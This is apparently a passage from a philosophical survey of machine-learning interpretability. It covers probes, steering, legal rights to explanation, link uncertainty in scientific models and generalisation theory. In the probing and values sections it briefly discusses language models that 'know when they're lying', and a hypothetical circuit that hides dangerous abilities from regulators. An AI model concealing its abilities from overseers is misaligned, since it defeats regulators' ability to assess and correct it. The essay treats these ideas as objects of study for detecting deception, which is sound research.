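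Researchers can do this fairly directly with the simplest probes. A linear probe multiplies the activity of each unit by a number and adds up the results, so its reading is w·h + b, where h is the list of activities, w is the list of numbers and b is a constant. The list w also defines a direction, and adding a positive multiple of w to h raises the reading. Researchers can therefore *steer* a network by replacing h with h + αw in the middle of a run, where α is a chosen strength, and letting the network continue.

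Steering also tests whether the network uses what the probe reads. Suppose a probe reads a running total of 6 after the 3 in the sum above, and a researcher changes the network's activity until the probe reads 7. If the network uses that total, its final answer should change from −1 to 0. If the answer stays at −1, the probe may have picked up something that the network contains but does not use.

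*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recounts how the same issue arose with language models. In 2023 two groups reported that probes could read from a language model's activity whether a statement was true. One group, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, titled its paper "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying". The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that existing probes generalised poorly, and they argued that a state carrying information about truth is not a belief unless it drives the model's behaviour appropriately. In 2024 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark responded with new datasets, and they intervened on the model's activity to check that the states the probes read also affected its outputs.

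Zednik was therefore too pessimistic about intervention, although he was right that a probe's reading alone does not explain how a network works. A successful intervention is not conclusive either, because it may change something other than what the researcher intended. Williams and colleagues cite Jacqueline Harding's argument that one method of erasing information from a network cannot separate the intended information from something merely correlated with it. They also describe experiments, published by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic in 2025, that planted states in language models and tested whether the models could report on them. In a later analysis, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald conclude that the results show that models can detect that something has changed, but not that they have direct access to what the planted state is about.

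Williams and colleagues use these exchanges to argue that interpretability researchers need philosophers to sharpen their concepts. For example, researchers use "feature" both for something inside a network and for the thing in the world that it represents, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the *vehicle* and the second the *content*. Zednik already relies on this distinction, since what-questions usually concern vehicles and why-questions concern contents. A researcher who finds that a network represents birthplace still has to find out which pattern of activity does so, and one who finds a pattern of activity still has to find out what it represents.

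Another example is the question of how to divide a network into parts. One popular tool splits a network's activity into more or fewer features depending on the researcher's settings, and many researchers take this as a sign that they have not yet found the correct split. Williams and colleagues reply that there may be no single correct one. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which is the real level, and the best way to divide up a network may likewise depend on whether the researcher wants to control its outputs or detect deception. Zednik made a similar point about people in different roles, but these researchers are all asking how the network works.

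### Kasirzadeh on values

Knowing how a network works is also not enough to decide what to do about it. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that each withhold information. One hides dangerous abilities from regulators, one suppresses the home addresses of public figures, and one withholds a diagnosis from users with sharp chest pain and sends them to emergency care. A method for detecting concealment might flag all three, though a developer should probably remove only the first.

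Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, makes a related objection to Zednik's whole approach. Matching methods to what people need to know leaves out social and moral values, and his six roles leave out ethicists, policy-makers and social scientists, who also judge explanations. In Kasirzadeh's example, a hiring algorithm rejects Nora, a competent applicant. The algorithm represents applicants by age, education, gender and time in their last job, and the explanation for Nora's rejection is that she is a woman. The explanation is true and Nora can understand it, but Kasirzadeh says it is not a good one, because the algorithm should not have used gender at all.

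Zednik could answer that this confuses explaining a decision with justifying it. "Because you are a woman" is a terrible justification, but it is the explanation Nora needs, since she cannot challenge the decision without it. He could also say that an ethicist who audits the system is an examiner, and that the examiner in his own example looks for discrimination by birthplace. This answers much of the objection about missing roles, but it works less well for policy-makers who have to decide whether anyone should build such a system.

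The objection is stronger when it concerns choices that people made before training. Perhaps Nora has overcome very difficult circumstances, and people in her society think that this should count in hiring. If none of the four inputs records it, no heatmap can highlight it. Kasirzadeh therefore wants explanations to cover how the designers represented applicants, what data they collected and what they told the algorithm to optimise, as well as which inputs mattered. She cites a real healthcare system whose designers used predicted costs to measure how much patients would benefit from care, with harmful results for Black patients. Zednik's why-question covers some of this, because it includes the environment in which a system learned. But none of the methods he reviews would uncover why the designers chose costs.

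### The right to an explanation in EU law

Zednik also used his questions to interpret the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. On his reading, it may entitle people to learn why a system reached a result about them, for example that a low income counted against them, but not how the system represents or calculates anything. He found this division reasonable because people own their data and the company owns the processes that handle it. He noted that lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation.

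In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that customers are entitled to an explanation of an automated credit assessment. The case, C-203/22, began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, but it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

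This largely supports Zednik. The Court's "how" concerns the use of a person's data, not the steps between input and output. A statement such as "with a higher income you would have passed" describes f near one customer's case, in terms the customer knows. But the words "actually applied" could be a problem for approximations like LIME, whose explanations may include reasons that the original system did not use.

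The law gives less support to his argument from ownership. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. The Court of Justice of the European Union also ruled out national laws that generally refuse access when a trade secret is at stake. Zednik suggested that society might sometimes rely on expert witnesses when individuals cannot understand a system themselves. The Court's procedure allows an authority to see more than the customer does, but the customer must still receive an explanation they can understand and use to challenge the decision.

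In the loan example a bank employee makes the final decision, but the GDPR's rule covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The Court had addressed this in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it. A bank that turns down nearly everyone with a score like 0.794 probably meets that condition.

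Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people significantly affected by certain high-risk systems a separate right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the decision's main elements (*Article 86*, reproduced on the legal website RGPD). Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to the trade association Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). Explaining the system's role goes beyond Zednik's four questions, because it concerns what the bank employee did with the score.

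It is less clear when people can use this right. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but the EU had postponed several of its rules shortly before. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, these include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which will apply to credit scoring only from 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Article 86* page shows that Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the EU did not postpone. A loan applicant could argue that the right already applies because the Act lists credit scoring by name, but a bank could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. For now, the applicant has a firmer claim under the GDPR.

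## Sullivan on understanding the world with an opaque model

Creel and Zednik are mainly concerned with what people know about a system. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan asks how much of that knowledge scientists need when they use the system to understand something else, such as a disease. She argues that the main obstacle to this understanding is *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model to its target phenomenon, rather than the model's opacity. She therefore rejects the idea that scientists who switch to neural networks are trading understanding for accuracy, which seems to follow from the view of many philosophers of science that simple models give the most understanding.

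### Schelling's checkerboard

The economist Thomas Schelling wanted to know whether people's mild preferences about their neighbours could segregate a city without racist institutions. He put two kinds of coins on a checkerboard and left some squares empty. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if fewer than 30 per cent of its neighbours are of its own kind, and this repeats until no coin moves. The board ends up segregated even though the rule allows for households that are content to be in a local minority. For example, a coin with eight neighbours stays where it is if only three of them match it.

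Schelling's model at first gave only a how-possibly explanation of segregation. Anyone could see how it worked, but nobody had evidence that the preferences it assumes decide where real people move. In the early 1990s W. A. V. Clark tested the model and found limited evidence that they do. Sullivan argues that the model could help to explain real segregation only once this evidence existed, although nobody had learned anything new about the model itself. If all segregation had turned out to come from institutional racism, the model would have explained none of it, however transparent it was.

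Explaining segregation still requires the model as well as Clark's evidence. The evidence concerns what people prefer, and the model shows how such mild preferences can add up to a segregated city.

### Harmless black boxes and one exception

Sullivan calls a step in a model an *implementation black box* if the user does not know in detail how the computer carries it out. A climate model might need to compute factorials, such as 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. One program sets up 4 × (3 × (2 × 1)) and multiplies from the inside out, while another keeps a running product: 1, 2, 6, 24. A climate scientist does not need to know which program the model uses. Similarly, someone using Schelling's model to study segregation does not need to know which coin moved when, or whether Schelling used a computer or a board.

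Sullivan makes an exception for cases in which the user knows only a model's inputs and outputs. Suppose a machine takes in a board of randomly scattered dots and returns a board with the dots in clusters. Nobody could use the machine to explain segregation without knowing the rule about neighbours. Background knowledge also matters. Someone who knows what a factorial is can use a sealed box that computes factorials, but someone who doesn't will learn little from it.

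Sullivan holds that neural networks do not fall under this exception. Developers know how they trained and tested a network, and saliency maps, a kind of heatmap, give them a rough idea of what it responds to. Much of the argument depends on this rough knowledge being enough.

### Three equally opaque networks

To show that the link matters more than opacity, Sullivan compares three networks that she considers equally opaque.

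One of Sullivan's examples is a neural network that distinguishes melanomas from harmless moles in photographs. Doctors have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance indicates cancer, and they use it to decide whether to take a biopsy. Because this link between appearance and cancer is strong, the network can help doctors understand why a particular mole needs attention. It can do so only for part of the population, since its developers trained it mostly on images of white skin.

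*Deep Patient* (Miotto, Li and colleagues, 2016) used a network trained on over 700,000 patients to condense each patient's hospital records into a summary, then predicted later illnesses from that summary. In tests on 76,214 patients and 78 diseases, it did significantly better than predictions from the raw records, and schizophrenia and severe diabetes were among its best results. Sullivan puts the gain in accuracy at 15 per cent. The link between the network and the diseases is partial. Medical knowledge guided the choice of diseases, but the network had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, and its developers suspected this was because doctors routinely test for it. The network may therefore be tracking doctors' decisions to order tests as well as the diseases.

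In the third case, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski trained a network on dating-site photographs of white Americans to recognise sexual orientation. Shown five photographs of a gay person and five of a straight person, it picked out the gay person 91 per cent of the time for men and 83 per cent for women, where chance is 50 per cent. These figures are areas under the curve (AUC), which measure how well a classifier ranks such pairs, so the 91 per cent figure does not mean that the network would correctly label 91 per cent of the men in a crowd.

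Wang and Kosinski presented the result as support for the theory that hormones in the womb influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But they acknowledged that many of the features the network used came from grooming and from how people pose for profile pictures, which have nothing to do with those hormones. Sullivan concludes that the link is very weak and that the network cannot explain why people differ in sexual orientation. The three networks are equally opaque but provide different amounts of understanding, so she attributes the difference to the strength of the link.

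### Räz and Beisbart's objections

The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart agree that links matter, but they point out that this does not make opacity irrelevant. A comparison that keeps opacity the same throughout cannot show what difference opacity makes. For that, one would need models with the same link and different opacity:

| | Strong link | Partial link | Weak link |
|---|---|---|---|
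| Opaque model | Melanoma network | Deep Patient | Orientation classifier |
| Transparent model of the same phenomenon | Missing | Missing | Missing |

Suppose dermatologists had a short checklist of colours and outlines that identified melanomas as accurately as the network, with the same medical evidence behind it. They would learn from the checklist which signs matter and how much each one counts, but from the network only that the signs are somewhere in the picture. The checklist seems to provide more understanding, which suggests that opacity reduces understanding even when the link between the model and the disease is strong.

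Räz and Beisbart also reject the analogy with factorials. One sentence can explain how to work out the factorial of any number, but nothing similar exists for a network that reads handwritten digits in black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels. There are 2<sup>784</sup> possible images, or about 10<sup>236</sup>, and the standard collection has labels for 70,000. Nobody can write down a rule that labels all the others correctly, and the rule that the network follows is too complicated to state. In Creel's terms, the network lacks functional transparency. Schelling's rule, by contrast, is short enough for people to reason with.

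Sullivan offers a possible answer in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, while replying to a 2022 chapter by Michael Tamir and Elay Shech. She says that users must know an algorithm's goal but often don't need to know how it achieves that goal. A program that draws a subway map has to connect the stations as they are connected in the city, but passengers don't need to know how it computed the connections. The digit network meets this standard, since everyone knows what it is for. But the standard looks too low, because the machine that clusters dots also has an obvious goal, and Sullivan agrees that such a machine explains nothing.

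Saliency maps may not supply the missing knowledge either. Each map describes how the network's output would respond to slight changes in one image, and a similar image may have a very different map. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues randomised either a trained network's weights or the labels in its training data to test whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. Some widely used methods produced maps that hardly changed, so those maps cannot reveal much about what the network learned.

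Räz and Beisbart accept that opaque networks can provide weaker kinds of understanding, for instance by revealing correlations or suggesting hypotheses, but deny that the networks provide anything close to a how-actually explanation. They even doubt that Deep Patient provides a how-possibly explanation of disease, because it shows how one could predict schizophrenia from medical records but not how schizophrenia could come about.

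Their most important objection is that understanding a model overlaps with securing its link to the phenomenon. In a well-known case, a network built to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die rated patients with asthma as low risk. The pattern in the data was real, but it came from how hospitals treated these patients. A doctor who took the rating as a reason to treat them less would have put them in danger. To find the problem, someone has to discover that the network lowers its risk rating for asthma, which is knowledge of the model, and then compare this with what hospitals do.

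In her reply to Tamir and Shech, Sullivan discusses the same case as a failure to represent the right target. She also writes that a central question is which aspects of a model's workings people must know to reduce link uncertainty. She thereby concedes much of what Räz and Beisbart want. She can still make the more modest claim that scientists often know enough about a network already, but whether they do has to be settled case by case.

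### Why networks generalise

Räz and Beisbart's further reason for doubt was that nobody fully understood why neural networks *generalise*, or do well on cases outside their training data. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues had randomly shuffled the labels in standard image collections. Networks could still learn the training images' labels, but only by memorising them. It was puzzling that networks that can do this do not simply memorise the real labels too.

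Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that older mathematics already explains much of this. What matters is how simple the solution is that a network ends up with, and not how many solutions it could represent. Leaving out a small correction, one version of the result for error rates is:

error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

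C is the size of the compressed network in bits, n is the number of training examples, and the inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ. If a network trained on a million images with two possible labels compresses to 20,000 bits, then with 99 per cent confidence its error on new images is at most about 8 percentage points higher than on the training images. But a network that has memorised a million random labels needs about a million bits. This raises the margin to 59 points, which guarantees nothing, because random guessing has an error rate of only 50 per cent.

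This shows why simple solutions generalise, but not why training finds them. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, report that researchers widely believe training favours simple functions, but have described this preference precisely only in very specific settings. Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, have since proposed a broader theory, in which much of the label noise ends up where it cannot affect predictions on new data. Generalisation is therefore much better understood than when Räz and Beisbart wrote, but still not fully explained.

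It is less clear that a full explanation would help scientists with this problem. Räz and Beisbart expected that a network with a proven limit on its errors would be unlikely to rely on misleading correlations. But results like the one above depend on new cases coming from the same source as the training data. The pneumonia network could satisfy such a guarantee, because patients with asthma would keep doing well as long as hospitals kept treating them the same way.

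### Higher stakes

Sullivan (2022) gives transparency a larger role in a later paper, *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*. *Inductive risk* is the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Many philosophers think scientists should demand more evidence when an error would do more harm. People have used theories that read character from faces to justify racism and eugenics, and gay people face discrimination in much of the world. Sullivan therefore sets a higher standard for the orientation classifier than for the melanoma network. Researchers need stronger evidence both for the link and about how the classifier reaches its results.

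Sullivan's own example shows why the second requirement matters. Saliency maps showed that the classifier relied heavily on makeup and hairstyle, so inspecting the model was one way to discover how weak the link was. She now allows that the limits of current explanation methods can prevent understanding when the stakes are high, even if not when they are low.

The paper is mostly about when scientists should *accept* that a model explains something. It is reasonable for that to depend on how much harm a mistake would do, even though the danger of the hormone theory doesn't affect whether it is true.

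### Missing mechanisms

Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, argues that the comparison with Schelling's model is misleading. Schelling had a mechanism but lacked data, whereas the developers of Deep Patient had a great deal of data, and good evidence that certain records go together with certain later diagnoses, but did not know what causes the connection. Jensen calls this *mechanism uncertainty*, and classes such networks as *phenomenological models*, which describe a regularity without identifying what produces it, rather than as toy models. A tide table compiled from old harbour records is a simple example, since sailors can rely on it without knowing about the moon's gravity. *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness* (2026) also compares networks with phenomenological models, and argues that people can build them with little regard for the theories of the field.

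Sullivan could answer that link uncertainty already includes uncertainty about causes, since she asks for evidence that the dependencies a model finds operate in the world. To that extent, she and Jensen disagree only about terminology. But Jensen's term is more useful to a researcher deciding what to do next. Records from another million patients would strengthen Deep Patient's correlations but might reveal nothing about why people develop schizophrenia. The term also fits the melanoma network, whose strong link concerns what melanomas look like, not what causes them.

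### From the network to the world

Researchers may study a network's workings to learn about the network itself or about the world. Freiesleben, König and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, call the first aim *model audit* and the second *scientific inference*, and warn that many explanation methods do not distinguish between them. They doubt that individual neurons can support scientific inference, because the same neuron may respond to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They propose instead using the whole network to estimate a statistical quantity.

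In their example, a teacher wants to know how pupils' maths grades relate to their grades in Portuguese, both on a scale from 0 to 20. The method has four steps:

1. State the question as a quantity, here E[Y | P], the average maths grade Y of pupils with Portuguese grade P.
2. Show how to get this quantity from a perfect model. If m(X) is the model's best prediction from everything known about a pupil, then E[Y | P] = E[m(X) | P]. In words, average the predictions for pupils with that Portuguese grade.
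3. Estimate the average with the real network and real data.
4. Work out how far the estimate could be off because the network is imperfect and the data are limited.

The network predicted maths grades much better than a straight line based on Portuguese grades alone, with a mean squared error of 8.9 instead of 16.0. The averages suggested that maths grades vary with Portuguese grades only between about 8 and 17. But the result is weak below 8, because very few pupils scored that low in Portuguese.

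Freiesleben and colleagues insist on averaging over realistic cases. LIME, by contrast, may test a classifier on photographs with patches missing. This can help an audit, but the classifier's response to pictures unlike any real one is poor evidence about the world. Even a good estimate from realistic cases shows only an association. Extra Portuguese lessons might not improve a pupil's maths, because grades in both subjects may depend on something else, such as support at home.

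McCormick (2026), in *Position*, uses Gregor Mendel's peas to show why more data of the same kind may not reveal a mechanism. When Mendel crossed hybrid plants with each other, they produced round yellow, round green, wrinkled yellow and wrinkled green seeds in a ratio of about 9:3:3:1. He explained this by factors that each plant inherits from its parents. But the ratio would be the same if a seed's shape and colour were just two weighted coin flips, each giving the more common trait three times out of four. Round yellow seeds, for example, would make up 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16 of the total. No number of seeds from this cross could distinguish the two accounts. Crossing a hybrid with a wrinkled green plant could, because Mendel's theory predicts equal numbers of all four kinds, while the coin flips would still give 9:3:3:1.

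McCormick trained 60 small networks on simulated seeds from the original cross and used them to predict the second one. The best networks predicted the original cross about equally well, but their predictions for the second cross varied. On average, a network's four predicted probabilities differed from the group's average by a total of 0.095. When the training data included the second cross and others, each labelled by type, this difference fell to 0.029.

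Someone could work out every step of a network trained only on the original cross and still not know how peas inherit their traits, because the training data fit both accounts of inheritance. McCormick therefore wants researchers who claim to have discovered a mechanism to state their assumptions and name at least one test that could prove the claim wrong. If several mechanisms fit the evidence, researchers should report them all, not only the one that a language model has turned into a convincing story.
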